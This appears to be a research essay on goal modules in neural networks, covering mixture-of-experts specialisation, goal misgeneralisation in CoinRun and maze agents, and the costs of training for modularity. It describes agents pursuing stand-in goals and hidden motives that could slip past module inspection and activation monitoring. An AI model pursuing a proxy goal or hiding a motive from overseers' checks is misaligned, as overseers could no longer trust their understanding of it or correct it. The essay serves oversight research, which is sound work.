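Part of the disagreement also comes from treating the expert as the natural unit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each unit inside the experts contributed on different kinds of text, then selected the top 6.25% in each layer for each kind. Across six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their selected units on average, whereas different kinds shared 15–24%. The models had units characteristic of medicine or mathematics, but those units were spread over experts that were also used for other subjects.

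The selected units depended on a task's format as well as its subject. Zhou and colleagues found that the units selected using multiple-choice questions and free writing in the same category overlapped by about 35%, compared with 61% for two samples of free writing and 67% for two samples of multiple choice. Someone who located a model's "medical units" with exam questions would miss many of the units that matter most when the model writes about medicine. A search for a goal module could also miss important units if all the tests had one format.

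Training can change which divisions form. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained two models with the same design and data. In the standard model, tokens sent to similar experts formed groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In the other model, EMO, training restricted all the tokens in a document to one limited pool of experts, which could differ between documents. This produced groups such as health, news reporting and US politics, although nobody had labelled the documents by topic.

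The new divisions were also functional. Keeping only the quarter of EMO's experts most relevant to a subject lowered scores on tests of that subject by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for the standard model. This is encouraging for efforts to shape modules through training, but the modules followed the grouping that training imposed. Tokens in one document usually share a topic, so grouping by document produced modules organized by topic. A tendency present in every document would not distinguish one group from another, and it could easily end up in the expert that EMO keeps active on every token.

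### Modules that track a stand-in for the goal

A module can also separate cleanly but contain the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

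Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected 59.13% of the relocated coins, only slightly more than the 55.50% collected by a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly ran into coins while moving right, and it kept going when it missed one.

The original experiments did not involve modules, but switching goals during training could produce a misleading module. Suppose that trainers alternate between rewarding coins, which are always at the right-hand end, and gems, which are always at the left. The network might develop a compact module with two settings. Changing the setting would reliably send the agent to the other object, so overseers would label the module "coin or gem", but it could just as well represent "right or left". However neat the module was, no test on the training levels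 could distinguish the two.

The remedy is to vary whatever feature of training links the goal to its stand-in. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that more randomisation improved it further. Very little reward can have depended on these levels. If an agent that ignored coins still ran into the relocated ones about 55% of the time, as the later baseline did, it would miss the coin in fewer than 1% of its training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent pursue them wherever they were.

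A little variation in training does not always stop an agent from relying on a stand-in for the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a square region in the top right-hand corner. The agent kept using the corner as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. In both games, the reward stayed the same and only the object's position changed. A programme that switches among hundreds of objectives could therefore still leave a stand-in intact if the objects always appeared in their usual places.

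Trainers also have to notice the stand-in before they can break the link. In another maze, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The line had appeared in random places during training, so position could not explain the choice. But the target had been both yellow and a line, so the agent could not learn from training whether colour or shape mattered.

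### Motives in the shared part, and routes around the module

A motive that is useful under every objective can develop even if no objective rewards it directly. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it tried to collect the keys shown in its own inventory at the edge of the screen.

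If the trainers had varied which chests earned a reward, keys would have been useful throughout. Switching between chests would not have directly trained the network to move its attraction to keys into the part that represented the current chest. Brown and Young found related evidence that agents came to value a feature more when their two successive goals shared it. The things that all objectives favour may thus become an agent's strongest preferences, and also the ones least likely to appear in its goal module.

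No experiment seems to have located such a motive in the shared part of a network. The closest evidence concerns computation that many inputs share. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analysed load balancing, a penalty that many developers use to spread tokens evenly over the experts. Write the representation of a token as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and $\xi_i$ is particular to this one. The router multiplies this by a matrix $P$ to give every expert a score:

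$$P h_i = P\mu + P\xi_i .$$

If $P\mu$ gave one expert a higher score than the others, all tokens would tend to go to that expert and the load would be uneven. The penalty therefore pushes $P\mu$ towards the same value for every expert. Adding the same number to every score does not change which expert scores highest, so what the tokens have in common stops affecting the choice, much as $R_0$ cancels in the difference between two rewards.

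The proof assumes a simplified penalty and small scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found signs of the effect in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used such a penalty, but not in models balanced by other means. The result is about routing and does not address goals, but it is an example in which pressure to tell inputs apart makes a network's switching mechanism ignore what those inputs share.

The penalty competes with the rest of the training loss, and some experts may still serve every subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined three models on questions from nine subject areas. In the layers they highlight, two to five experts received 30–70% of the routing weight across all subjects. These experts tended to handle grammar and words that frame a question, such as "which" and "suppose", while specialised terms went to many different experts.

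Wang, Xu and colleagues measured routing mainly at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions often end similarly, so their common format may explain some of the overlap, especially given the effect of format that Zhou and colleagues found. Wang, Xu and colleagues also disabled the shared experts in single layers of one model, and the share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer. They did not systematically compare this with disabling other experts that were used as heavily, so the drop may show only that removing a large part of a layer's computation is harmful. Finding that subjects share experts for grammar is also weak evidence that they would share experts for a motive. Still, the study does suggest that an overseer who compares subjects to find modules could overlook some of the most influential parts of the network.

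A module can have an accurate label without controlling the behaviour the label describes. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combined separately trained experts in mathematics, code and general knowledge with an ordinary language model, then trained a router to choose among them. Without load balancing, the mathematics expert dominated across subjects, and the router's probability of choosing the code expert fell to zero in some layers. The label "code expert" correctly described how the developers had trained that module, but the module did nothing in those layers, so deleting it there could not have affected the code the model wrote.

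The CoinRun agent is an example that more directly involves goals. Its training method used an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow and helped to train the actor. The critic is therefore the natural first place to look for the agent's values. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high estimates near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall at the end passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving through it in all 114 trials. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to pursue the coin.

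Gradient routing reduces the mismatch between modules and overseers' goals by controlling which data each part of the network learns from. However, the rest of the network can still learn from unlabelled examples what the labelled region was supposed to hold.

### Does the world supply the right divisions?

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives more reason for hope. It holds that a few summary facts capture most of what matters about how one part of the world affects another, and that many kinds of minds will discover the same summaries. For example, predicting whether a key will open a lock requires knowing the key's shape, not the position of every atom in it. The AI Safety Camp group argued that these summaries mark boundaries between things that can change independently, such as temperature and terrain, so a network that has to cope with such changes should divide into modules where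 people would draw the boundaries. If haste is a natural concept, it might then get its own module even though no objective singles it out.

Some evidence supports the idea that networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, they agree more about which things are similar to each other. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists several proposed reasons for convergence. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. The paper also notes that the extent of convergence is unclear.

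Models may also converge only in the early stages of processing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they agreed mostly in how they processed their inputs and diverged in how they reasoned. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so some of the agreement comes from the models' common design. The paper compares the models to mammals, whose early visual systems are much alike but whose systems for planning and decisions differ. If that comparison is right, models converge least in planning and decisions, where overseers would most want convergence because an agent's goals affect these more than its perception.

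An AI system can share our concepts without sharing our goals. To go wrong, the CoinRun agent only had to value "the right-hand end of the level" instead of "coin", and the maze agent "yellow" instead of "line". In each pair, the two concepts are equally natural. The natural abstraction hypothesis could therefore be true and still not predict which of two natural concepts an agent will pursue.

There are many sensible ways to divide things up, and a network's design and training also help determine where the boundaries between its modules fall. Wang, Bhagia and Min changed a training constraint and obtained, from the same data, either grammatical categories such as prepositions or topics such as health, both of which people use.

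Lasy and colleagues argue that putting unrelated features in one expert can be efficient, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. By that logic, a motive that is seldom active might share a module with an unrelated skill. People can often recognise individual features, but the modules that contain them can be mixtures. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found other patterns that were hard to interpret. When different models answered the same mathematics question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions.

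Natural abstraction therefore gives overseers some reason to expect that they could understand a goal module's contents if they found one, but much less reason to expect that everything outside the module is harmless.

### What an inspected module can hide

A well-understood module might make oversight worse if people took it as proof that they understood the agent. In the invented example, overseers could find the colour module, read it correctly and change it, so all their tests of the module would succeed even though the agent still trampled flowers.

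The swap test from the previous section cannot detect a motive that both agents share. If the original agent and its retrained copy both earned the same speed bonus, their haste cancels out of the transfer score, just as $R_0$ cancels out of the difference between the rewards. The score could therefore be a perfect 1 even if the swap left the motive overseers care about unchanged.

Monitoring which modules are active has a similar weakness. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could look for mismatches, such as a model answering a mathematics question with experts associated with creative writing. This could catch some unusual behaviour, but a motive that operates in every task would not produce a mismatch. Checking only the experts that a prompt activates is also not enough, because Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that prompts with different meanings could activate nearly identical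 experts, with differences appearing only once the model began to write its answer.

Herbst and colleagues warn against trusting their own labels too much, because a short description can hide the effects of a particular prompt, quirks of the dataset, or interactions between experts. They recommend testing labels by disabling experts and trying unfamiliar inputs, and advise against relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety.

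Overseers can also test for what a goal module leaves out. They could put something fragile on the shortest route and try every setting of the module. If the agent breaks it equally often whether the module is set to red keys, blue keys or something else, the cause is probably outside the module. This works only for harms that someone thinks to test for, but it draws attention to behaviour that stays the same when the goal changes.

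An experiment could test whether a known goal module makes people less careful. Trainers could give a group of agents a hidden motive that never varies, such as a small bonus for staying close to walls. One team of inspectors would receive the agents and a correct map of their colour modules, and another would receive only the agents. Both teams would have the same time to list everything the agents pursue. If the team with the map found the hidden motive less often, the module would have made inspectors worse at their most important task. No published study appears to have tried this.

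## What training for modularity costs

Developers might not use a goal module, even one that works as hoped, if it makes systems much more expensive to train or worse at their jobs. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates these two problems. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing the whole lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

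This test of training is more lenient than asking whether a method needs the same resources as its rivals. Suppose a team is eight months ahead and an ordinary training run takes six months. A method that doubles the length of the run would still leave the team two months ahead, but a team that started only three months ahead would fall behind. Hubinger wants proposals to be competitive as well as safe because building nothing would be safe but wouldn't affect what other developers build.

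Training for modularity mainly hurts training competitiveness, because developers have to let the network relearn after each switch, build many related objectives, label data, and check that modules have formed. Separate parts may also share less of what they learn. That can hurt both kinds of competitiveness, because a network that stores the same skill twice may need more training and more parameters, and extra parameters usually make it more expensive to run.

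### Relearning after each switch

Suppose the objective changes every $T$ training steps, and the network then needs $r$ steps to get back to its earlier performance. If $r$ is less than $T$, the share of training lost is

$$\frac{r}{T},$$

and the run has to be longer by a factor of $1/(1 - r/T)$ to provide the same amount of useful training. If recovery takes 200 steps out of every 1,000, the loss is 20% and the run has to be 25% longer.

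The share of training lost to recovering from goal switches can vary widely. If Clune and colleagues' retina networks switched goals every 300 generations and kept recovering at the speeds measured after a single switch, those evolved with a connection cost would spend 2.5% of their training recovering, and those evolved without one would spend 48%.

Longer intervals reduce the loss but may also prevent modules from forming, as happened in both the 2009 matrix model and Clune and colleagues' simulations. There may be no interval that is long enough to keep the loss acceptable and short enough for modules to form.

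Recovery should get faster as modules form. If the first recovery takes 1,000 steps and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the recoveries together take less than 2,000 steps, however many switches there are. If recovery never gets faster, recovering from 100 switches takes 100,000 steps. Switching therefore adds the most training steps when it isn't producing modules, and a developer who tracks recovery times could abandon a failing run early. Sandbrink and colleagues' gated networks recovered quickly after the first few switches, but Chen and Murata's alternating network ended with lower training accuracy than the fixed-goal one.

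The formula overstates the loss if the network learns something useful while it recovers, and understates the loss if the finished system needs only a few of the objectives, because the formula counts all the time after recovery as useful. Developers could avoid relearning by giving the network a goal cue and mixing the objectives in every batch, but then the network might learn a separate set of skills for each goal.

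### Building objectives, labelling data and checking the result

Writing many objectives may not be much harder than writing a few. With ten scoring rules, trainers can create 1,023 objectives by choosing which rules to include. Scoring takes almost no work in a game, where a program can tell whether the agent has picked up a key. Rewarding good advice or sound research would take far more work, since each rule might need its own tests or human raters. Each rule also gives the system another way to earn reward without doing what the trainers intended, and combining rules could create loopholes that none of them has on its own.

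Gradient routing needs labels, though Shilov and colleagues got good results after labelling only part of the relevant data, as did Ward and colleagues. Their labels recorded what language a text was in or whether an attempt cheated, which a person or program can often recognise. But trainers could label actions by motive only if they already had the insight into goals that the method is supposed to provide.

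For subjects, at least, the cost of separation can be small, as Roland and colleagues' results with GRAM suggest.

Checking can also require many extra training runs if runs often fail. Hubinger points out, about a different proposal, that regular checks could make a method uncompetitive if systems rarely pass them. If a fraction $q$ of runs succeed and developers can tell only at the end, they need $1/q$ runs on average for each success. Clune and colleagues' connection cost separated the left and right inputs in 56% of runs, and at that rate developers would need about 1.8 runs per success. Checks partway through would reduce the waste only if the modules that form early last until the end.

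### Why mixing goals and skills may be more efficient

Some people who have thought about AI alignment doubt that a competitive system would keep its goals separate from its planning and its knowledge of the world, because mixing them is more efficient. An agent that only seeks keys can sort what it sees into keys, obstacles and everything else. An agent with an adjustable goal module has to learn distinctions it may never use, such as the one between coins and gems, in case someone sets the module to seek one of them.

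Planning has a similar problem. An agent made of separate parts might take a goal, predict where each course of action would lead, and choose the best one. With four possible moves at each step, looking ten steps ahead could mean comparing $4^{10}$ sequences, or about a million. An agent trained for one goal can instead do most of the computation for planning during training, by learning which move is good in each situation. It then needs only one pass through its network per move.

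End-to-end training, which adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result, may also weaken any separation that does form between modules. When a plan turns out badly, gradient descent changes the planner as well as the goal module, so the planner becomes specialised for the goals it is usually given. If the goal is nearly always a key, the planner may start to favour keys whatever the goal module's setting. Developers could prevent this by training the planner separately, but they would lose some of the improvement that comes from training the parts together.

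Work on varying goals supports this argument. Kashtan and colleagues (2009) note that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and are usually closer to optimal. Even when simulated evolution starts from a modular solution, it quickly moves away from it, because there is nearly always a mutation that connects the modules and improves performance.

The argument is strongest for a system that has one job. An agent that has learned only which moves lead to keys may be useless to an owner who wants coins, and retraining it also costs money. People give a general-purpose assistant a new task with almost every request, so it can't rely on habits that suit a single goal. Competition may therefore favour systems that represent their current instructions flexibly. But competition would not push systems to isolate motives that help with every request, such as pleasing human raters.

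### Why a developer might refuse even a small cost

Ngo's proposed curriculum starts with competition between agents and ends with question answering. It is based on the claim that safer kinds of training tend to be harder routes to general intelligence. In competition, an agent's opponents improve as it does, so it always has harder problems to solve, but it may also learn to deceive or attack. A question-answering system might not pursue goals at all, but many researchers expected that it would more easily learn to answer difficult questions if it could first act in some world and connect words to things.

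He hopes that safer training is harder mainly at the start. An agent that is already fairly intelligent explores well enough to learn from tasks that rarely give rewards, and people can make language tasks almost as hard as they like. If he is right, developers could move a capable agent to safer training without slowing its progress much. One reader accepted his ordering but thought the added safety would be tiny compared with the total risk.

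The success of language models has since made his proposed ordering less convincing. Developers built the leading AI systems by starting with text prediction and adding reinforcement learning later, so the safer kind of training was not too hard to start with. He had already noticed that language models were being trained in the opposite order. Still, the later stages added abilities that developers wanted, and training on longer and more open-ended tasks could bring back the danger he described.

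A developer facing competition might reject safer training even at a modest cost, because it would bear the whole cost while much of the benefit went to other people. Customers can compare how well two systems write code, but they can't see whether either has a goal module. Small costs also compound. Five safety methods that each lengthen training by 10% together lengthen it by 61%. A developer willing to accept some delay for safety might prefer to use that time for methods with better evidence. If every developer had to bear the same cost, none would fall behind the others because of it.

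### When varying goals made evolution faster

Varying goals can sometimes save more time than it costs. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, counted how many generations a random population needed to reach a given goal. They defined the speedup as

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{fixed}}}{T_{\text{varying}}},$$

where each $T$ is the median number of generations needed to find a perfect solution. A speedup of 10 means that evolution with a fixed goal took ten times as long.

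Modularly varying goals gave the largest speedups. For the hardest logic-circuit goals, Kashtan and colleagues measured a speedup of 95 ± 45. In *Switching Goals*, a Weizmann Institute article about the research, Kashtan's example of modular variation is repeatedly exchanging an OR for an AND, as in the 2005 circuits. Varying goals at random usually disrupted the search and rarely made it faster.

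The speedup grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to $T_{\text{fixed}}^{0.7}$ according to the 2009 paper. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when goals are fixed, its speedup should be about five times as large ($10^{0.7} \approx 5$), so it should take only about twice as long when goals vary. If anything similar happened in large neural networks, switching goals might save enough training time to make up for its overhead on the problems that developers find most expensive.

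The 2007 study suggests that varying goals speed up evolution by pushing populations away from local fitness maxima, which are solutions that no small change can improve even though better ones exist elsewhere. Gradient descent in very large networks seems less prone to getting stuck in this way, so varying goals may save less time there.

The matrix model also shows that a speedup does not always mean learning a task sooner. With a fixed goal, the slow part was reducing the connection cost after the outputs were nearly correct. A developer who cares only about correct outputs would not need to wait for that part.

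Later simulations have given mixed results. Lapo Frati, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, and other researchers evolved many populations in a range of changing environments. The changes helped some populations find better solutions and hindered others, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025). A student thesis found that evolution was faster with a fixed goal than with switching goals on the NK model, an artificial test problem in which each part's effect depends on several others. Whether switching saves time depends heavily on the goals and the problem.

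### Data savings that training often fails to find

Modules could also reduce the amount of data a network needs. Suppose the answer to a problem depends on six inputs, each with ten possible values. A table of every combination would have a million entries. But if the answer is the sum of six separate functions, one for each input, six tables of ten entries are enough.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, work out a more general version of this idea. They consider tasks of the form

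$$y(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j(U_j^{\mathsf T} x),$$

where $x$ is a list of $m$ numbers, each $U_j$ reduces it to a few numbers, and each $y_j$ is a separate function of those few. In their theory, the number of examples an undivided network needs grows exponentially with $m$. For a network whose modules have the same form as the task, the number does not depend on $m$, because each module only ever has to handle a few numbers.

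Their experiments were less favourable. On a task built from sine waves, an ordinary modular network needed more data than an undivided one. The researchers then added a step before training that looked for ways to reduce the input so that small weights could fit the data. Modular networks that started from these reductions did better than both earlier networks. In a variant where each module's input depended on $x$ in a more complicated way, the average test loss was 1.30 for the undivided network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular one and 0.39 with the added step. The amount of data needed still grew with the number of inputs, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

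They also built knowledge of the task into their networks. They matched the number of modules to the number of parts in the task, added the modules' outputs together as the task did, and adapted the extra step to each problem's structure. Developers would not know the right division for a general-purpose system. It is also unclear whether goals and skills combine by addition, except in unusual designs such as Dulberg and colleagues' agent with one learner per need. A goal usually determines how an agent should use its skills, rather than adding another term to the output.

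*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) measured how much networks lose when they fail to find the right division. The study trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 rules. An input indicated which rule applied, much as a goal cue would. For example, given 1 and 2, the correct answer might be 3 under an addition rule and 2 under a multiplication rule.

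They compared an undivided network with three modular systems, each with as many modules as there were rules. The first system learned how much weight to give each module based on the whole input, and the second learned this from the cue alone. In the third, they assigned one module to each rule.

The system with assigned modules usually performed best, particularly with many rules, and learned faster. The modular system that had to find its own division beat the undivided network only slightly, and with few rules the undivided network was often as good or better. Using only the cue to choose modules helped somewhat, but the modules still did not specialise properly, which suggests that a goal cue may not be enough to produce a clean division.

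A common failure was for one module to handle several rules while another did almost nothing. One of the measures that Mittal and colleagues used for this is

$$C = 1 - R\,p_{\min},$$

where $R$ is the number of rules and $p_{\min}$ is the average weight given to the least-used module. With four modules, $C$ is 0 if all are used equally, 0.6 if the least-used one gets 10% of the weight, and 1 if it gets none. The problem became worse as the number of rules grew, which is also when good specialisation would have helped most.

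Their networks received new data at every step, so the study does not test whether modules help a network learn from less data. It also did not tune the training settings for each model, which might have narrowed the gap. But it suggests that much of the drawback of modularity comes from the difficulty of finding a good division, since the networks that already had one performed well. Even a good division helps only with tasks that suit it, as Johnston and Fusi found when they taught modular networks new contexts.

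### What separately trained experts cost

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) provides a more realistic measurement, using language models. It lets several organisations contribute to one model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts with the same public 7-billion-parameter model, adds an expert, and trains that expert on its own data while the public model stays frozen. The experts then go into a single model, whose router chooses among them for each token. Nobody has to train the experts together, although an optional step adjusts the router using public data.

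Shi and colleagues compared this with training a mixture-of-experts model on all the data at once. They used four experts, covering public web text, mathematics, educational text and code. Joint training used about twice as much computation for the same data, so they made one comparison with equal computation and another with equal data. They averaged the scores over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
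|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

When computation was the limit, separate training did slightly better than joint training. When data was the limit, it scored 3.7 points lower and improved on the public model about three-quarters as much. The loss varied by task. On code, FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the model trained jointly on the same data scored 27.0, while on a group of question-answering and reading tasks they scored 59.8 and 60.2. These tests used only 100 examples per subtask, so small differences may not mean much.

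The experts had to be trained alongside the same frozen public model. A version trained without it scored only 38.8, hardly better than the public model alone. Separate training therefore still relied on a large shared part, and in the finished model the router often sent inputs to the public expert too.

The combined model can take more computation to run. In a larger test, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a stronger public model. The combined model averaged 52.8, versus 49.8 for an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation, but used 2.5 times as much computation to produce its answers. A developer might accept the extra computation for better answers in mathematics, but it would be hard to justify for a system that serves millions of simple requests.

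Modularity also has benefits to weigh against these costs. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected its other abilities. EMO, the 2026 model whose training gave each document a limited pool of experts, still works well on a subject when only the most relevant experts are kept. Customers might pay for such features regardless of their views on AI safety.

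### The unmeasured cost of separating goals

Many developers already build mixture-of-experts models to save computation, so they clearly do not object to modularity in general. Competition encourages this kind of modularity, but the experts divide up words, topics and formats, or sources of data in FlexOlmo's case. None of these designs separates a system's goals from its skills, so their costs are only a rough guide to the cost of a goal module.

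In small systems, separating goals can improve performance, as it did for Dulberg and colleagues' agent. But no one appears to have published a measurement of how much performance a large language model or a large reinforcement learner loses when it is given a separate goal module. The loss could be a few per cent or large enough to make the method impractical.

To measure how much extra computation training for modularity takes, researchers could train an ordinary model and a varied-goal model to the same level of ability and compare the computation used. If the ordinary model needed 100 units and the varied-goal model needed 115, the varied-goal model took 15% more computation. The totals should include failed runs, and researchers should separately report the cost of building the objectives, labeling the data and testing the modules. They should also record how much computation each finished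 model needs to produce an answer.

Measuring the extra cost at one model size would not be enough, because it could change as models grow. Developers would accept a cost that fell from 15% to 10% much more easily than one that rose from 15% to 40%. The parts of Béna and Goodman's small networks specialized only when resources were tight, so larger models might need more pressure to form modules, which could raise the extra cost.
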